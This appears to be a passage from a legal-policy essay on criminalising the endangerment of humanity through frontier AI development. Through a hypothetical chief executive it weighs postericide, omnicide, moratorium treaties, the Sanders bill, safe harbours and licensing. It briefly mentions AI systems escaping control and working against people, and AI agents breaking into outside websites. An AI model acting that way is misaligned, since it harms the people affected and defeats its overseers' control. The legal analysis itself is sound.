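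In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed using punitive damages after smaller accidents to deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a company's project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of harm and a 10% chance of a minor accident with the same cause. The expected cost of the disaster is $5 billion, so a court would add $50 billion ($5 billion ÷ 0.1) to the bill for the minor accident. The company would then have a reason to worry about the disaster before it happened. But the US Supreme Court rarely allows punitive damages of more than nine times the actual loss, and a break-in that copies some health statistics causes almost no loss. The method also fails for the invented executive because the sums are too large. At $10 million per life, a 5% chance of killing four billion people has an expected cost of $2 quadrillion, more than fifteen times the world's annual economic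 output.

Most of the dead in variant B might be foreigners, and a national court can decline to hear foreigners' claims. After the Bhopal gas leak, Indian victims sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in the United States, but in 1986 a New York judge sent the cases to India. The company settled there in 1989 for $470 million. A California judge could likewise tell the families to sue at home. An award there would be worth little unless the company had assets in their country or an American court agreed to enforce it.

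## Should endangering humanity be made an international crime?

Homicide law applies only after someone has died, and legislators wrote most endangerment offences with cars, guns and dangerous chemicals in mind. A few scholars and campaigners want an international crime that specifically covers risking humanity's survival, as the chief executive in the invented case is doing, but none of their proposals is law.

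### Postericide and omnicide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes a crime called postericide, which a person would commit by "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She thinks that probably only groups such as states and multinational companies could act systematically enough to create this danger, but individuals would stand trial for their part in it.

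McKinnon considers humanity near extinction when there is an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out the species if it continued. A small population that can reliably have children is therefore not near extinction, but a population of billions is if something will kill everyone tomorrow. The criminal act is conduct of a type that creates such a mechanism or makes an existing one worse.

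The prosecutor would only have to prove that the accused's act belonged to a dangerous type, not that the act itself could have caused a catastrophe. Under drink-driving laws, similarly, a driver over the limit is guilty even if the journey was uneventful, because legislators set the limit by looking at how often people with that much alcohol in their blood kill someone.

McKinnon thinks the law doesn't need an exact probability of extinction, which nobody can give. She borrows a threshold from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that people may ignore precise probabilities above a minimum likelihood if the possible loss is massive and the cost of preventing it is not excessive. Shue considers a loss likely enough when people understand well how it would happen and the conditions for it are building up.

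The philosopher Émile Torres has proposed a narrower crime called omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. Torres considers it distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity, and wants a convention on it soon because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could let many governments and private groups cause extinction. Omnicide would cover a doomsday cult that engineered a virus to kill everyone, but not people who endanger humanity without intending to destroy it.

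### Why it might belong in international law

Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and some philosophers think this makes it far worse than any other disaster. Derek Parfit thought the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people was much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. McKinnon does not rely on this argument. Parfit's reasons include the loss of future experiences and knowledge, and she doubts that international criminal law exists to protect such things. She argues instead that people who lived through a near-extinction would lose their security, meaning reliable access, now and in the future, to basic goods such as food, health and freedom from violence.

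McKinnon then considers several theories of what international criminal law is for. One of them, by the philosopher Larry May, almost rules out the crime she proposes. May thinks a crime against humanity must normally target its victims as members of a group, such as a religion, and a danger to everyone doesn't do that. He requires this because such attacks treat people as members of a group they did not choose. McKinnon calls this requirement the weak part of his theory, since nobody chooses to be a victim of any serious attack on their rights.

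She prefers the view of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman that international law may intervene when a state commits or permits widespread or systematic violations of basic rights. She also draws on Antony Duff, who thinks a criminal trial calls people to account before the community they have wronged. Here that community is humanity, perhaps including people not yet born.

The argument from rights is incomplete in variant A, because the company hasn't yet violated anyone's right to life. McKinnon completes it by treating serious danger as damage to people's security. This is plausible for a 5% chance of killing most people. But every power station makes somebody slightly less secure, so much depends on where legislators set the threshold for criminal danger.

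### What the chief executive could be guilty of

The chief executive hopes that everyone will survive, so omnicide does not apply. Postericide might apply, even in variant A, but the prosecutor would face several difficulties.

The executive's memo predicts the death of most people. If the system killed half of humanity and then stopped, four billion people would remain, about as many as were alive in 1974, so the disaster would not be a near-extinction. The prosecutor would have to show that the killing would probably continue. This is easier to show if a system has escaped control and is working against people than if it has caused a single accident.

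Shue's threshold is a bigger obstacle. McKinnon herself says there is far less evidence or reliable theory for some dangers, including AI, than for climate change or nuclear war. The prosecutor could reply that researchers can describe in outline how loss of control would happen, and that AI agents broke into real websites in 2026. But Shue's wording requires a good understanding, which an outline does not provide, so the defence probably has the better argument.

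The 5% figure is less of a problem. McKinnon cites the 2006 Stern Review on climate economics, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, the cumulative chance reaches 5% after about 51 years (1 − 0.999⁵¹), and the executive runs a comparable risk in a single project. However, Shue was writing about when societies should act to prevent climate disaster. A court needs firmer evidence to send someone to prison than a government reasonably needs to spend money averting an imprecisely known danger.

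The executive might also avoid liability because of how recklessness is defined. In McKinnon's account, reckless people are conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible. An executive who sincerely believes that careless rivals make the risk acceptable would not meet this definition. The drafters of a statute would do better to require only awareness of the danger and let the court decide whether imposing it was justified.

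The 10,000 deaths in variant B would make little difference, because the crime doesn't require victims and the deaths are not a near-extinction. A malfunction that killed thousands would be evidence that the system was dangerous, but it wouldn't prove that the system could kill everyone.

Another proposal would require the accused to have intended to develop the technology, rather than to cause deaths. It appears in a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A note to Article IX suggests extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". (The draft defines ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.) The executive is building the system deliberately, but would deny doing so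 at anyone's expense.

| Proposed crime | State of mind | Does it cover the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Omnicide | Intent to destroy humanity | No |
| Postericide | Intent or recklessness | Perhaps, if the court accepts that the training run is of a type that could lead to near-extinction |
| Crimes against humanity, extended to superintelligence | Deliberately seeking to build it at humanity's expense | Unclear, and only if the system would be a superintelligence |

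### Borrowing from the ICC to enforce a moratorium

Under all these definitions, a court would have to judge how dangerous an AI system was. It would be much easier to prove that someone had broken an agreed limit.

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), Oscar Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, considers how a treaty with such a limit might work, for instance a cap on the computing power developers can use. Proposals for checking compliance are usually modeled on nuclear and other arms inspections. But private companies do most AI development, and Pearce argues that negotiators should also study the ICC, the leading international body that enforces obligations against individuals.

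Pearce thinks an AI treaty could copy the rule that the ICC steps in only when national courts fail to act. It could also draw on ICC members' duties to cooperate with the court, since a company, its staff and its data centres may all be in different countries. He is particularly worried about a company that breaks the limit in a country with lax rules and then sells the result elsewhere. No single national regulator could review everything such a company did worldwide.

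Pearce acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The ICC tries only human beings, while the main targets of an AI treaty would be companies. The crimes it tries also seem far more heinous than exceeding a computing limit. Pearce thinks governments would be unlikely to let an international criminal court try dangerous AI development. He suggests that the treaty include a penalty like those in the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

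His proposal also assumes that states have already agreed to the moratorium, which is a much larger step than choosing how to enforce it. Once they had, a prosecution could be fairly simple. The hypothetical company used more than 10^26 operations, and prosecutors could confirm this from chip records and electricity bills, without expert testimony about extinction. The ICC's system of cooperation is a less promising model, because members sometimes ignore their duty to arrest people. An AI treaty would need something stronger, such as cutting off a country's supply of chips.

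### Punishing people when nothing has happened

The most natural objection to these crimes is that they punish people who have hurt no one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises this objection to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would send violators to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason points out that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

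The objection that people shouldn't be punished before they cause harm is weak as a general principle. Countries punish drunk drivers who get home safely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, compares the bill's prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which apply even if no weapon is detonated. A crime that required the catastrophe itself would also be almost useless against the chief executive whose project has a 5% chance of killing most people. Most likely no catastrophe would happen, so there would be no crime to prosecute, and if one did happen, there might be no court left to try the case.

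International criminal law has a partial precedent for a crime of endangerment too, although McKinnon thinks there is none. Opinio Juris' *Can Ecocide Save the Planet?* (2020) quotes the war crime of launching an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive damage to the environment. The crime is launching the attack, so a commander can be guilty even if the missiles fail to explode. But it is not a precedent for punishing recklessness, because it requires knowledge that the damage will follow.

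The objection is more convincing as a complaint about evidence and fair warning. Legislators based the drink-driving limit on crash statistics, but no such statistics exist for AI systems that kill most people. The Sanders bill bans any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six such traits, beginning with the capacity to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research. Its sponsors have said existing models can automate research, so, as Reason argues, the bill might outlaw systems that leading companies already use every day. The sponsors may want that, but a court would still struggle to decide what "greatly" means.

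A numerical limit gives developers fair warning of what the law covers. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had set rules for them. The hypothetical training run is at least ten times over that limit, so the company couldn't claim it had no warning. But the limit would stop some harmless projects and miss a dangerous system trained with less computing power.

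### Crimes defined after the event

Some people expect punishment to come without a new law. In her 2026 essay *Holly's basilisk*, Holly Elmore imagines a disaster small enough to survive but frightening enough to make the world stop developing AI. She predicts that the world would then prosecute the developers, perhaps at the "Berkeley trials". If they argued that no law had forbidden their work, she would remind them that Nazi leaders made the same argument at Nuremberg.

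The plea failed there, but the precedent is narrower than Elmore suggests. Mackintosh (2021) notes that the charters of the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals added crimes against humanity to the existing list of international crimes. The name was new, but murder and enslavement were already crimes almost everywhere. The Nuremberg judges also limited convictions for crimes against humanity to conduct connected with the war.

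The Nuremberg judges' main answer to the charge of retroactivity concerned wars of aggression. They reasoned that leaders who attacked their neighbours in breach of treaties must have known they were doing wrong, so it would be more unjust to let them go than to punish them. Training a frontier model breaks no treaty, and many governments encourage it. The chief executive knew of the danger, but that isn't the same as knowing that the work was criminal.

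The law has also become stricter about retroactive criminal punishment since 1946. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids it, except for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law that nations recognised at the time. Its drafters included this exception largely to protect the Nuremberg judgments. To use it, prosecutors at the Berkeley trials would have to show that the world's legal systems already treated building a risky AI model as a crime, and in general they don't.

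Those legal systems do treat reckless killing as a crime. States can fairly set up a new court after a disaster if it applies law that was already in force. In 2000, for example, a Scottish court sat in the Netherlands to try two Libyans for the Lockerbie bombing, and it applied the ordinary Scots law of murder. After variant B, a special court could similarly try the chief executive for manslaughter under the law that applied at the time of the training run, but it could not fairly convict the executive of postericide, which was not yet a crime.

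Elmore also wants the prospect of trials to frighten developers now. This threat could backfire with people who think they have already done enough to go to prison, since they would gain nothing by stopping. A law passed in advance gives them a better reason to stop, because it punishes only what they do after it takes effect. It can still cover older models if it also bans possessing or operating them, as the Sanders bill does, because keeping a system running is new conduct.

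### Thousands of contributors

Building a frontier model takes engineers, chip suppliers, investors and officials, and it can seem arbitrary to punish only a few of them. One of McKinnon's examples shows how hard it can be to assign blame. An oil company quietly pays scientists to develop a way to cool the planet with reflective particles. Governments come to rely on the technology and are slow to give up fossil fuels. Fifty years later the company collapses in a financial crash, the cooling stops, and the world heats up by 7°C or more. McKinnon deliberately doesn't settle who is at fault.

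The crime of aggression applies only to leaders, not ordinary soldiers. A law on postericide could limit the number of defendants in the same way, by applying only to people with the power to stop the project, such as the chief executive and the board. There may not be many essential technical staff either. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

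This rule would exempt most engineers, which is defensible because many know only their own part of the work. Prosecuting engineers would also expose safety researchers to charges, because their tests may help persuade a company to go ahead. Small shareholders are even further from the decision, but ministers may be able to stop a training run. Governments would more readily accept the crime if it excluded ministers, but the law would then punish an executive for taking a risk that a minister had knowingly approved.

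### Deterrence and fairness

Druzin and colleagues concede that responsibility may seem moot if a superintelligent system ends humanity. The threat of prison may do little to deter an executive who expects either to die or to own the most valuable technology ever made. Similarly, Elmore has noticed that people she meets are afraid of being left out of the elite in a future with superintelligence, but not of how a world that had paused AI might treat them.

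An endangerment offence would help because the police could act before the catastrophe. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and a frontier training run is hard to hide because it takes months and a great deal of electricity. The law might have more effect on a company's partners than on its chief executive, who has already accepted a 5% chance of dying and might well accept some chance of prison too. Banks and chip suppliers have much less to gain from the project, and many would withdraw if they risked prosecution.

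A trial could be worthwhile even if it deterred nobody. McKinnon, following Duff, thinks that trials publicly declare certain acts to be wrong, and a society may want to declare that gambling with everyone's life is wrong. But a law that did nothing else would not reduce the 5% risk.

Any international crime would also reach some developers and not others. Until 2022, every person the ICC had publicly charged was African. Branch and Minkova, writing about ecocide, argue that anyone proposing a new crime must address the lessons of the court's record. A crime of endangering humanity might put a British or Canadian executive in prison while American and Chinese companies carried on.

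If prosecutors stopped only the AI companies within their reach, rivals elsewhere would gain customers and staff, and the total danger could rise if those rivals were less careful. The usual defence of selective prosecution is that letting one murderer escape doesn't make it unjust to convict another. That works for war crimes, where jailing one general doesn't normally help a general in another war, but it doesn't address this risk in AI. Governments might also use a vague crime to cripple foreign competitors. McKinnon accepts that there may be good strategic reasons not to push for reform if it would make international criminal law more fragile. Those reasons are strong now that the ICC is under American sanctions.

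### Would anyone still write the memo?

The best evidence against the chief executive is a document the executive wrote voluntarily, and if postericide became a crime, the next executive probably wouldn't write one. McKinnon raises the broader concern that the law could increase the danger by leading rich and powerful people to go to great lengths to hide what they were doing. She counts this as an argument for leaving the law as it is.

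Politicians have already begun to use developers' warnings against them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports the senator's proposal alongside the companies' admission that they may not be able to control their models. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another American bill, lists warnings from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei among the reasons for legislating, including Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon". Developers have continued to issue warnings so far. Some leaders presumably believe them, and companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks. But the threat of prison would give developers a much stronger reason to stay silent than an unwelcome bill does.

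Staying silent about a risk would not make anyone innocent, because a person who avoids estimating it because they suspect the answer will be alarming is already aware of it. Employees could testify about what they had heard, and destroying documents to frustrate an investigation is itself a crime. But without written estimates, the prosecutor would have a weaker case, and regulators and the public would lose information that might have led somebody to stop the project. The company would also understand the risk less well, since people often think more carefully when they have to write down a number.

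There is some evidence that being candid about risk can hurt a company in court. In experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to be harsher on companies that had weighed the cost of safety measures against the lives those measures would save. This gives companies a reason to skip an analysis that a careful company should do.

The law could require every developer to tell a regulator how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and how it reached that figure, and could make lying a crime. American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, though their executives do. But a lie would be hard to prove. A company that privately feared a 5% risk could report 0.5%, and the regulator could not use repeated trials to check the figure.

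A regulator could check forecasts of smaller and more frequent events. For example, it could ask each developer how likely its agents are to break into an outside computer in the next six months, and compare the answers with what happens. It could also require developers to report estimates from staff who disagree with the official figure. A developer whose forecasts of small incidents were always too low would find it hard to defend a reassuring forecast about extinction.

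Another approach is a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), a bill, would protect a frontier developer from liability if its model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage in certain ways. The protection would apply only if the developer had published a safety protocol and a report on its tests, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

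Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill while Anthropic opposed it, with Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". As introduced, the bill doesn't go quite that far, because reckless developers remain liable. But this exception makes the bill a poor way to encourage candour about risk. An executive who wrote down a 5% risk would have supplied evidence of recklessness, and would be more likely to lose the protection than one who published the same safety protocol without ever giving a figure.

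A better safe harbour would protect the estimate itself. If a company gave the regulator an honest estimate, the regulator could use it to stop the project, but prosecutors could not use it to prove what the company's executives knew. American aviation has had a similar scheme since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use them to punish the pilots. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, however, so it does not protect people in the most serious cases, which are the ones that matter here. A safe harbour for estimates might also lead executives to put every damaging fact into their filings to keep it out of court, so the protection should cover only the filed estimate and not other evidence of the same knowledge.

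The law could also make the executive's beliefs irrelevant. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out a case for strict-liability offences, which require no guilty state of mind, for developers whose AI agents create risks to society as a whole. It compares escaped agents to chemicals that leak into rivers and seriously endanger public health. Under such an offence, suppressing a memo that showed what an executive believed would gain nothing, because prosecutors would not need to prove it. Slabe's objection to convicting careful developers would still apply, and the paper acknowledges an argument that researchers are already trying to achieve adequate safety.

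*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, avoids having to establish what developers believed by presuming that any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. States can agree to such a presumption among themselves, but the ICC could not simply adopt it in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt and the judges may not shift that burden to the accused. The draft is more lenient about accidental discoveries, and would require each country to give researchers a secure way to report banned findings they had made by mistake.

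### A crime, a licence or a treaty

Licensing is better suited than a criminal trial to deciding whether a training run should begin, which is the decision that matters most. A regulator can refuse permission because the company has failed to show that its system is safe, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The regulator can also grant permission on condition that outsiders test the system at each stage. A refusal would be easy to justify for a system with a 5% chance of killing most people.

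Licensing also gives companies a reason to be less candid about risk, because a high estimate could lose them the licence. But the regulator can test the model, so it relies less than a prosecutor does on what the chief executive wrote down. The regulator's main weakness is that it normally has no power outside its own country.

A treaty could deal with rivals in other countries, partly through enforcement measures that no criminal court could take. Under *Article I*, from If Anyone Builds It, governments would promise neither to build superintelligence nor to let anyone build it on their territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap the scale of AI training and track AI chips to check compliance. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of that proposal, states could impose sanctions on those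 who tried to build superintelligence anyway and, if all else failed, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on their facilities.

Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban, because none has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. Governments do share an interest in survival, but each may also hope that its own companies will manage to control the technology. The agreement's proposers admit that the political will for it does not yet exist, and warn that advances in AI could make its limits less effective.

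Of the three, only criminal law can put an individual in prison. This matters because a company can treat a fine as a business expense, and a treaty penalises governments for choices that executives made. A criminal offence can also cover people who train a model in secret and never apply for a licence.

| Means | What it adds | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Personal punishment and public condemnation | Judge whether each new system is safe enough to build |
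| Licensing | A decision before training starts, with conditions and inspections | Stop rivals in other countries |
| Treaty | Common limits for competing countries | Imprison anyone, unless states also create an offence |

Under the Sanders bill, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, violators could go to prison, and the United States would seek agreements with other countries. Companies that broke the ban would also face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The bill remains a proposal, and on its own it would bind only people and companies subject to American law.

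The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how a treaty can lead to prison sentences without an international court. Its members must make it a crime for anyone on their territory, and for their citizens abroad, to do what the treaty forbids governments to do. An AI treaty could likewise require every member to punish anyone who knowingly trained a model above an agreed size without a licence. In the invented case, the prosecutor would then need the chip records and proof that the executive knew there was no licence. The memo about the 5% risk would matter mainly at sentencing, so the company would still have some reason to avoid putting such estimates in writing.
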